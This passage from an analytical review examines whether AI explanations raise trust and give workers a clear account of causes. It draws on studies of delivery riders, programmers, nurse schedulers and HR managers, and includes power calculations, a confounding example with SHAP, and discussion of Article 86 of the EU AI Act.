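Perceived reliability predicts trust about three times as strongly as perceived explanation quality does. The link between perceived explanation quality and trust is only just statistically significant.

These weights can't show what causes trust. Everyone saw the same answer and explanation, so the differences in ratings must have come from the participants. Their general attitude to AI may have raised or lowered their ratings of reliability, explanation quality and trust together. More experienced users did give lower ratings on all three. People may also have judged the explanation to be good because they already trusted the AI.

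The comparison between the two predictors is also biased against explanation quality. The trust questionnaire included the statement that generative AI "provides reliable output", so the reliability rating was partly predicting another rating of reliability. A single rating is also a noisy measure, and when two related ratings are both noisy, a regression can easily attribute the influence of one to the other.

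The survey is even less informative about how reliability and explanation quality combine, because Bilal and colleagues did not test whether explanation quality mattered more to people who considered the AI reliable. Their reliability item also covered accuracy and consistency together, so a low rating could mean that a person thought the AI was wrong, inconsistent or both. The researchers describe their findings as associations and recommend experiments that vary reliability and explanations.

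### What a decisive experiment needs

Such an experiment would have to make instability visible without changing anything else. Officers could see each application before and after a harmless edit, along with the decision a model made on each version. One model would keep its decision after the edit, and the other would sometimes change it. Both models should be right equally often, or officers might lose trust in the unstable one because of its mistakes.

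If the researchers want to test fidelity, they should make the good and poor explanations equally convincing, which a separate group could check by rating them. They should also confirm the fidelity by computation, rotate the applications between conditions, and record separately how often officers accept right and wrong decisions.

The number of participants is a bigger obstacle. Suppose N people are divided equally among the four conditions, and their trust scores have a standard deviation of σ. To measure the average effect of good explanations, researchers compare one half of the participants with the other half:

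standard error of the average effect = 2σ / √N

The difference of differences combines four averages, each based on only a quarter of the participants, and its standard error is twice as large:

standard error of the difference of differences = 4σ / √N

For an 80% chance of a significant result in a two-sided test at the 5% level, an effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. If the effect is 0.3σ, the numbers are

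average effect: N = (2.8 × 2 / 0.3)² ≈ 350
difference of differences: N = (2.8 × 4 / 0.3)² ≈ 1,400

Finding out whether two effects combine takes four times as many people as finding an average effect of the same size.

The required number also depends on which of the four possibilities is true. Suppose a good explanation raises trust in a stable model by 0.3 standard deviations.

| If good explanations... | Effect with the unstable model | Difference of differences | People needed |
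|---|---|---|---|
| expose instability | −0.3σ | 0.6σ | about 350 |
| matter only above some level | 0 | 0.3σ | about 1,400 |
| make up for some of the instability | 0.45σ | −0.15σ | about 5,600 |

Exposure would be the easiest to find. Showing that the effects add up would be the hardest, because a result near zero could never rule out a small interaction. Even with 1,400 people, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.2σ in each direction.

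None of the experiments in this area is close to that size. Any four of Papenmeier's nine conditions contain about 127 people, enough to detect a difference of differences of about one standard deviation. Experiments this small miss most interactions of realistic size and tend to overestimate the ones they detect.

Researchers could recruit fewer people by having each person use both models, as Hunsicker's participants saw both accurate and inaccurate scores. If people's trust in the two models correlates at 0.5, about 350 people would be enough to detect a difference of differences of 0.3σ. But people who use a stable model and an unstable one in the same session will notice the contrast, which a loan officer with only one model would never see. A sensible compromise would be to give each person one model and both kinds of explanation, in separate blocks and random order. That would require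 about the same number of people, although some might judge the second kind of explanation by comparison with the first.

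## Whether explanations give workers a clear account of causes

Unlike the loan officer, who can overrule the model, many workers are in the applicant's position. Software gives them tasks, rates them and sometimes fines them, and its explanation may be the only one they get. Senoner and Feuerriegel (2023) argue in *Augmented intelligence* that insight into an AI's decisions can help overcome aversion to algorithms in manufacturing and build trust. *When AI Becomes Your Boss*, in the Journal of Management Studies, predicts that clear explanations will give delivery riders more control over their work.

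Both hopes depend on workers being able to learn from an explanation what caused a decision. "What caused a decision" could mean at least three things, and an explanation that is right about one may leave out the others.

### Three meanings of "cause"

Suppose a delivery platform's model scores each late delivery from 0 to 100 and fines the rider if the score is 50 or above. A rider arrives 12 minutes late because the restaurant was slow to cook the food. The model gives the delivery a score of 58, and the platform fines the rider, who might ask three questions:

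- **What in the data moved the model?** The 12 minutes did, along with two earlier late deliveries that month.
- **What in the world made the delivery late?** The restaurant did.
- **What could the rider do differently?** The rider could perhaps turn down orders from that restaurant, or report the delay before setting off.

If the platform doesn't record when the food was ready, a faithful explanation of the score can't include the restaurant's delay, even though the rider wouldn't have been fined without the delay. The table shows what this rider would learn from three common kinds of explanation.

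| Explanation | What moved the model | What made the delivery late | What the rider could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution: "Average score 30; minutes late +20; earlier late deliveries +8" | Yes, if it is faithful | No | No |
| Counterfactual: "If you had arrived three minutes earlier, we would not have fined you" | Partly, since it names one change that would have reversed the decision | No | It gives a target but no way to reach it |
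| General rule: "We usually fine riders who are at least ten minutes late" | Partly, since it leaves out the earlier deliveries | No | It gives a target for future deliveries |

None of these explanations mentions the restaurant. The counterfactual is probably the most useful to the rider but, like the one about the loan applicant's income, it describes only the model. Information Age's *AI bosses causing headaches for gig workers* gives a different example, in which the explanation shows how another route would have avoided the lateness. That is a claim about traffic, and the platform could get it wrong even if it had a perfect explanation of its own model.

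### Why an attribution is not evidence about the world

A model can predict well from facts that cause nothing. Suppose another model predicts whether a delivery will be late, and the only thing it knows is whether the rider took the main road or the canal path. It learned from these 200 invented deliveries:

| | Late by main road | Late by canal path |
|---|---|---|
| Wet days | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 |
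| Dry days | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| All days | 42 of 100 | 18 of 100 |

The model predicts a 42% risk of lateness for deliveries on the main road and 18% for those on the canal path. The average is 30%, so SHAP gives the main road a score of +12 percentage points. This score is perfectly faithful to the model, but the delays come from rain, and riders tend to take the main road when it rains. On either route, half of deliveries are late on wet days and a tenth are late on dry days, so switching to the canal path wouldn't help.

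Rain is a confounder here, meaning that it affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, give the standard definition of an average causal effect:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

Y(1) is the outcome if the rider takes the main road, and Y(0) is the outcome if the same rider takes the canal path in the same conditions. Only one of the two ever happens, so researchers have to estimate the other, either by assigning routes at random or by comparing deliveries that are otherwise alike. Half of the deliveries were on wet days, so comparing like with like gives

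0.5 × (50% − 50%) + 0.5 × (10% − 10%) = 0

A counterfactual explanation can mislead in the same way, because a change that lowers the predicted risk may not lower the actual risk. "On the canal path, your predicted risk would have been 18%" is true of the model but bad advice for a rider who wants to be more punctual. It might still be useful if the platform gave its best shifts to riders with a low predicted risk, because the rider could then get better shifts by changing route without becoming more punctual.

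Giving the model weather data would fix this example, since the route would then get a score of zero. But the platform may also lack data on other causes, such as roadworks or slow restaurants, and neither high fidelity nor high robustness would reveal these gaps.

### An experiment with delivery riders

The largest experiment on this question with people who actually do such work is by Yang, Lu and Cooke (2025), in *Demystifying AI for the workforce*. They recruited 1,107 gig workers from a major food delivery platform in China and asked them to respond to a scenario involving a decision by an AI manager. They compared factual explanations, which describe what produced the decision, with counterfactual ones. They also compared local explanations, which concern the worker's own case, with global ones, which concern how the system works across all cases. For the late rider, the four combinations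 might look like this (the wording is invented):

| | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| **Factual** | "We fined you because you were 12 minutes late and had two earlier late deliveries." | "Fines depend on how late riders are and how often." |
| **Counterfactual** | "If you had arrived three minutes earlier, we would not have fined you." | "Riders who arrive less than ten minutes late usually avoid a fine." |

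Riders accepted the AI's decision more readily after counterfactual explanations than after factual ones, and after local explanations than after global ones. This is good evidence that the content of an explanation matters, which several studies comparing an explanation with none could not show. It also makes sense that riders would prefer explanations about their own case and about what would have changed it. But these comparisons don't show how much any kind of explanation improves on giving none.

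According to the paper's abstract, combining local and counterfactual explanations reduces their positive effects, which could mean several things. Suppose acceptance is 4.0 out of 7 with a global factual explanation, and making the explanation either local or counterfactual raises it to 4.5. If the two effects added up, an explanation that was both would score 5.0. A reduced effect could mean a score of 4.7, which would still be the best of the four, 4.3, which would be worse than either change alone, or 3.8, which would be the worst of all.

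A platform should avoid the combination only in the last two cases. *TMI AI* (2026), an account of the research from Macquarie University, where two of the researchers are based, describes a drop in acceptance when workers get both. This suggests one of these cases, but the account doesn't give the scores or what the drop is measured from.

### Whether overload explains the result

Yang and colleagues attribute the result to cognitive overload. On this account, the rider has to work through the details of the case to follow a local explanation and imagine a different course of events to follow a counterfactual one. Doing both at once takes more effort than the information is worth, especially while cycling through traffic.

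This is plausible, but the participants were responding to a scenario, not riding a bicycle, so any overload can't have come from traffic. The evidence would be stronger with a direct measure of overload, such as how much effort the explanations took or how many questions about them riders answered correctly, but the journal's summary includes none.

The researchers also ran a follow-up study with a simplified scenario and additional controls, and found the same effects. They present this as confirmation, and it does make a chance result less likely. But if the combination did harm by giving people too much to think about, a simpler scenario should have reduced that harm. The follow-up therefore adds little support for the overload account, unless the explanations were just as complicated as before.

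The examples in the journal's summary don't fit the account very well either. The overwhelming explanation tells a rider called Alex that his rating fell because his "latency in the downtown zone" increased by 15% relative to the global average and his acceptance rate deviated from the optimum. The better one advises him to accept the next two orders within 30 seconds. Both are about Alex's own case, but the first contains no counterfactual. The second tells him what to change, so it is much closer to the combination that supposedly overwhelms people. The two examples differ in length and jargon.

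The better example also shows that an explanation can be easy to act on without giving a clear account of causes. Alex learns that he should accept orders faster, but not that late deliveries lowered his rating. If he follows the advice but keeps arriving late, his rating may continue to fall.

There are at least two other possible reasons. Telling riders exactly how they could have avoided a fine may sound like blaming them for it. Riders can also check this kind of explanation against their own experience more easily than other kinds. A rider who reads "if you had taken the canal path, you would have been on time" may know that the path was flooded, and would then reject the explanation because they understood it.

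A new experiment could distinguish these accounts by giving some riders a time limit and asking all of them what the explanation meant. If overload is the cause, riders should be more accepting when they have more time, and those who misunderstand the explanation should be the least accepting. If riders feel blamed or know the explanation is wrong, more time shouldn't help. Keeping the explanations equally long would also help show whether a platform should drop the counterfactual or just shorten the text.

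All of this concerns whether workers accept decisions, not whether they understand them. An explanation that focuses on arriving three minutes earlier might make the late rider accept the fine by drawing attention away from the restaurant. In the experiment, workers who accepted the decisions also had better relations with the platform's management, but riders who already liked the platform may have been more willing to accept its decisions.

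### Other people subject to AI decisions

Yu and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making Transparency and Employees’ Trust*, asked 235 people with work experience in China to imagine working for a car company in a team where an AI assigned the tasks. Some read only what the AI had decided, while others also read about its reasons and how it reached the decision.

People who read more rated the AI as more transparent, at 5.01 out of 7 compared with 4.47. Trust rose by only 0.086 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.229 to 0.401. The upper end is about a third of a standard deviation, so the experiment could have missed an effect like the one in the egg-cooker study. (The paper's group sizes also add up to 225, not 235.)

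Yu and Li argue that transparency has two opposing effects. It makes the AI seem more effective, which raises trust, but it also makes people uncomfortable, perhaps because an AI that can explain itself seems more human and more likely to replace them. Their estimates let us calculate the size of each path from transparency to trust:

through perceived transparency alone: 0.544 × 0.203 ≈ 0.110
through perceived effectiveness: 0.544 × 0.277 × 0.734 ≈ 0.111
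through discomfort: 0.544 × 0.184 × (−0.146) ≈ −0.015

Discomfort cancels only about an eighth of the gain through effectiveness. The three paths add up to about 0.21, and the total is close to zero mainly because of a remaining effect of −0.119 that the model doesn't explain. That effect isn't statistically significant either. The study therefore gives weak evidence that discomfort matters and almost none that it explains why transparency so often fails to raise trust.

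It also provides little evidence on whether explanations give workers a clear account of causes. The transparency questions were about whether people could see plenty of information about the AI's logic, and someone could agree with that without understanding any of the information.

*The challenge of understanding explanations for user trust in AI* reports an experiment in which people saw a job match from a mock-up algorithm called JobMatcher. The match contained something that should have damaged their trust, and the researchers varied how the system explained the match. The explanations had limited effect on people's trust in the algorithm and on how well they understood the match. The result for understanding is a more serious problem for the claim that explanations clarify causes than a null result for trust would be, because an explanation can reasonably leave trust unchanged if it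 helps people understand a bad match.

### Workers who use AI advice

A rider has to decide whether to contest a fine and how to avoid the next one, while a programmer or ward manager who uses AI advice has to decide whether the advice is any good. Knowing what the AI based its advice on helps them judge it, because they can compare that with what they know about the job.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on 34 people with programming experience, about half of them software engineers or developers. Each participant reviewed nine proposed changes to real Python code with help from GPT-4o and decided whether to accept them. For three of the changes, they saw only GPT-4o's recommendation to accept or reject. For another three, they also saw its list of comments. For the remaining three,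 they saw the recommendation, the comments and detailed explanations linked to highlighted pieces of code.

Average trust was 3.41 out of 5 with the recommendation alone, 3.77 with comments and 3.99 with full explanations. Only the difference between the first and last was significant after correction for multiple tests. The full version had about 790 words of comments and explanations per change, although participants had to hover over the highlighted code to read the explanations. Its high trust rating suggests that a lot of text doesn't always overwhelm people, but programmers at a screen have more time than riders and could ignore whatever they didn't want to read.

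People agreed with the AI most often when shown comments alone, in 91 of 102 decisions (89.2%). Gao and colleagues suggest that the full explanations may have prompted people to question the AI more. That would be encouraging if the recommendations they questioned were incorrect, but the agreement rate doesn't show whether they were. A flaw in the shuffling also distributed the code changes unevenly across the three versions, so part of the difference may come from the code.

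On individual trust questions, explanations significantly affected whether people felt confident that the system worked well and whether they could count on it to be correct, but had no significant effect on whether they found its outputs predictable. If the explanations had made clear what drove the recommendations, we would most expect an improvement in predictability. However, the study had only 34 people and could have missed a modest improvement.

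The programmers also had no guarantee that the explanations were faithful. GPT-4o first wrote its comments and recommendation, then explained the comments and highlighted the relevant code in response to a second prompt. The highlights were supposed to show which code had most influenced the decision, but the model produced them after it had decided. The researchers accept that such explanations may be rationalisations. People's trust may therefore have risen because of unchecked explanations of what caused the decision.

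In a hospital study, the explanations were much more likely to be faithful. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, built a system that suggests changes to nurses' shifts. It gives each schedule penalty points for problems such as too many or too few nurses, and looks for single changes that reduce the total. The explanation, such as "reduction of overstaffing", names the penalty that the change reduces most, so it comes directly from the calculation that produced the advice.

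Twelve ward managers or assistant managers and four other nurses each judged six suggestions with explanations and six without. They accepted 72 of the 96 suggestions with explanations and 71 of the 96 without. Their confidence in their decisions was also almost the same (5.75 and 5.69 out of 7), although they generally liked the explanations. These results show no sign of a useful effect, but sixteen people are too few to rule one out.

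Experienced planners may not have needed the explanations, because they could see from the schedule that a shift had too many nurses. The explanations gave managers a faithful account of the system's last step, but didn't cover why it expected too many nurses. That depended on a separate forecast of patients' care needs and staff absences, which was the part managers were least able to check.

Eye tracking gives a possible reason for concern, because the median share of time participants spent looking at the schedule fell from 71.2% to 63.5% when they had explanations. Rollwagen and colleagues think the explanations reduced the need to check the advice against the schedule. Similarly, rationales may have replaced some checking in the MIT Solve study. But the schedule explanations also gave people more to read, which would lower the schedule's share of viewing time even if they checked it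 just as carefully.

Two other experiments on people at work are less favourable to explanations. In a randomised study of workers, explaining the algorithm did not raise trust and unexpectedly lowered intention to use AI, even though workers who trusted AI more also intended to use it more. In an online experiment, 410 HR managers in Germany saw recruitment dashboards either without explanations or with explanations based on important features, counterfactuals or the model's criteria. Managers with at least moderate knowledge of AI found the dashboards more helpful and trustworthy when they included explanations. However, the explanations did not improve managers' objective understanding, and complex ones may have made it worse.

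The HR managers' results are probably the clearest warning against measuring causal clarity by asking people whether they understand, as Truss and colleagues did.

### Direct tests of causal explanations

The computer scientist Andreas Holzinger and colleagues designed the System Causability Scale, a questionnaire to measure how well explanations work for their users. People rate ten statements from 1 to 5, including one that the explanations helped them understand causality. The score is the total divided by 50.

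The scale is quick to use and makes studies easier to compare, but like Shin's concept of causability, it depends on what users perceive. It also doesn't separate the three meanings of "cause". A rider who read that the main road had added 12 percentage points to the risk of lateness might strongly agree that the explanation had helped with causality, then avoid the main road and still arrive late in the rain.

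Factory inspection may be one of the easier cases. Heatmaps like the one in the study by Truss and colleagues reportedly help inspectors find more defects. A heatmap shows which part of a circuit board influenced the model's decision, and the inspector can then check that part. If there is a crack there, it is both the reason for the model's decision and the defect in the board. The first two meanings of "cause" then coincide, so a faithful explanation of the model is also useful information about the product. This benefit doesn't extend to the late rider, whose explanation points to the 12 minutes and not to the restaurant. The reported improvement also came from giving inspectors heatmaps, without comparing them with a causal explanation.

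Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller made that kind of comparison, but with players of strategy games instead of workers. They studied AI agents that had learned to play MicroRTS, a simple war game in which two sides collect resources and build units. From recorded games, they estimated how the number of one kind of unit affected the number of another, and drew the results as a graph with arrows. One arrow might show that building more barracks leads to more soldiers. They also accounted for how long the game had lasted, since two numbers may rise together only because both tend to rise at the same stage. Time plays the same role as rain in the delivery example.

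Eight experienced players looked at positions from the game and predicted what would happen a few steps later. With a causal graph, they got eight out of eight predictions right. With SHAP scores, they got four out of eight. The totals suggest that each player answered one question with each kind of explanation. If so, four players did better with the graph and none did better with SHAP. Even if the two were equally helpful, all four would favour the same one with a probability of

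2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8

so the result could easily be chance. The players with SHAP scores could also look back at earlier positions, which the players with graphs couldn't, and the two questions were different. The researchers describe the evidence as exploratory. Players gave the graphs average trust ratings above 4 out of 5, but they didn't rate the SHAP scores in the same way, so the ratings can't show that causal explanations earn more trust.

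Graphs can also be unclear. One player was puzzled by a pair of arrows showing that two kinds of unit each reduced the other. After the experimenter helped, the player realised that the arrows represented a trade-off, since resources spent on one kind can't be spent on the other. A rider would have to interpret such a graph without that help.

A bigger obstacle to using this method at work is that it assumes the data include every variable that matters. That is reasonable in a game where both players can see the whole board, but a delivery platform would have to record the weather, closed roads and when the food was ready. The graphs also describe patterns in how the agents play and are not meant to show the computation inside them. They are therefore better suited to the second meaning of "cause" than the first, and a rider who wants to contest a fine needs to know both kinds of cause.

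A fair test would ask workers after each explanation what influenced the model's decision, what caused the outcome, and what they could do next time. To know the right answers, the researchers could make some deliveries late because of the restaurant and others because of the route. No such experiment seems to have been published. Without one, the claim that explanations give workers a clear account of causes is mostly unsupported, although the riders' experiment suggests that workers value being told what would have changed the decision.

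### What workers can do with an explanation

Knowing that the restaurant was slow helps a rider only if someone at the platform will listen. Alexi Edwards, a delivery worker and union delegate in Australia, told Information Age that he often has to get past a "hostile AI gatekeeper" to reach a human support officer at DoorDash. The company did not respond before the article appeared. Since 2024, Australian law has let gig workers challenge unfair removal from a platform, and the Fair Work Commission has ordered Uber to repay one driver's lost wages. An explanation of what influenced the model's decision could show a worker which facts to dispute in such a challenge.

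Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that organisations base on high-risk AI systems. High-risk systems include those used to hire workers, evaluate them and end their contracts. The decision must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rider whose account the platform closed would have a much stronger claim than one who received a small fine.

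Article 86 requires the organisation to give a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This mostly concerns the first meaning of "cause". The article doesn't expressly require the organisation to tell workers what would have changed the decision, even though this information made riders more accepting in the experiment. It also doesn't require the organisation to investigate why the delivery was late. Macquarie University warns that a system could meet transparency rules and still overload workers with complex information, although a very confusing explanation would be hard to describe as "clear and meaningful".

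Workers may have to wait before this right is of much use. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, with a new date of 2 December 2027 for systems used in employment. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so lawyers could disagree about whether workers can rely on it before then.
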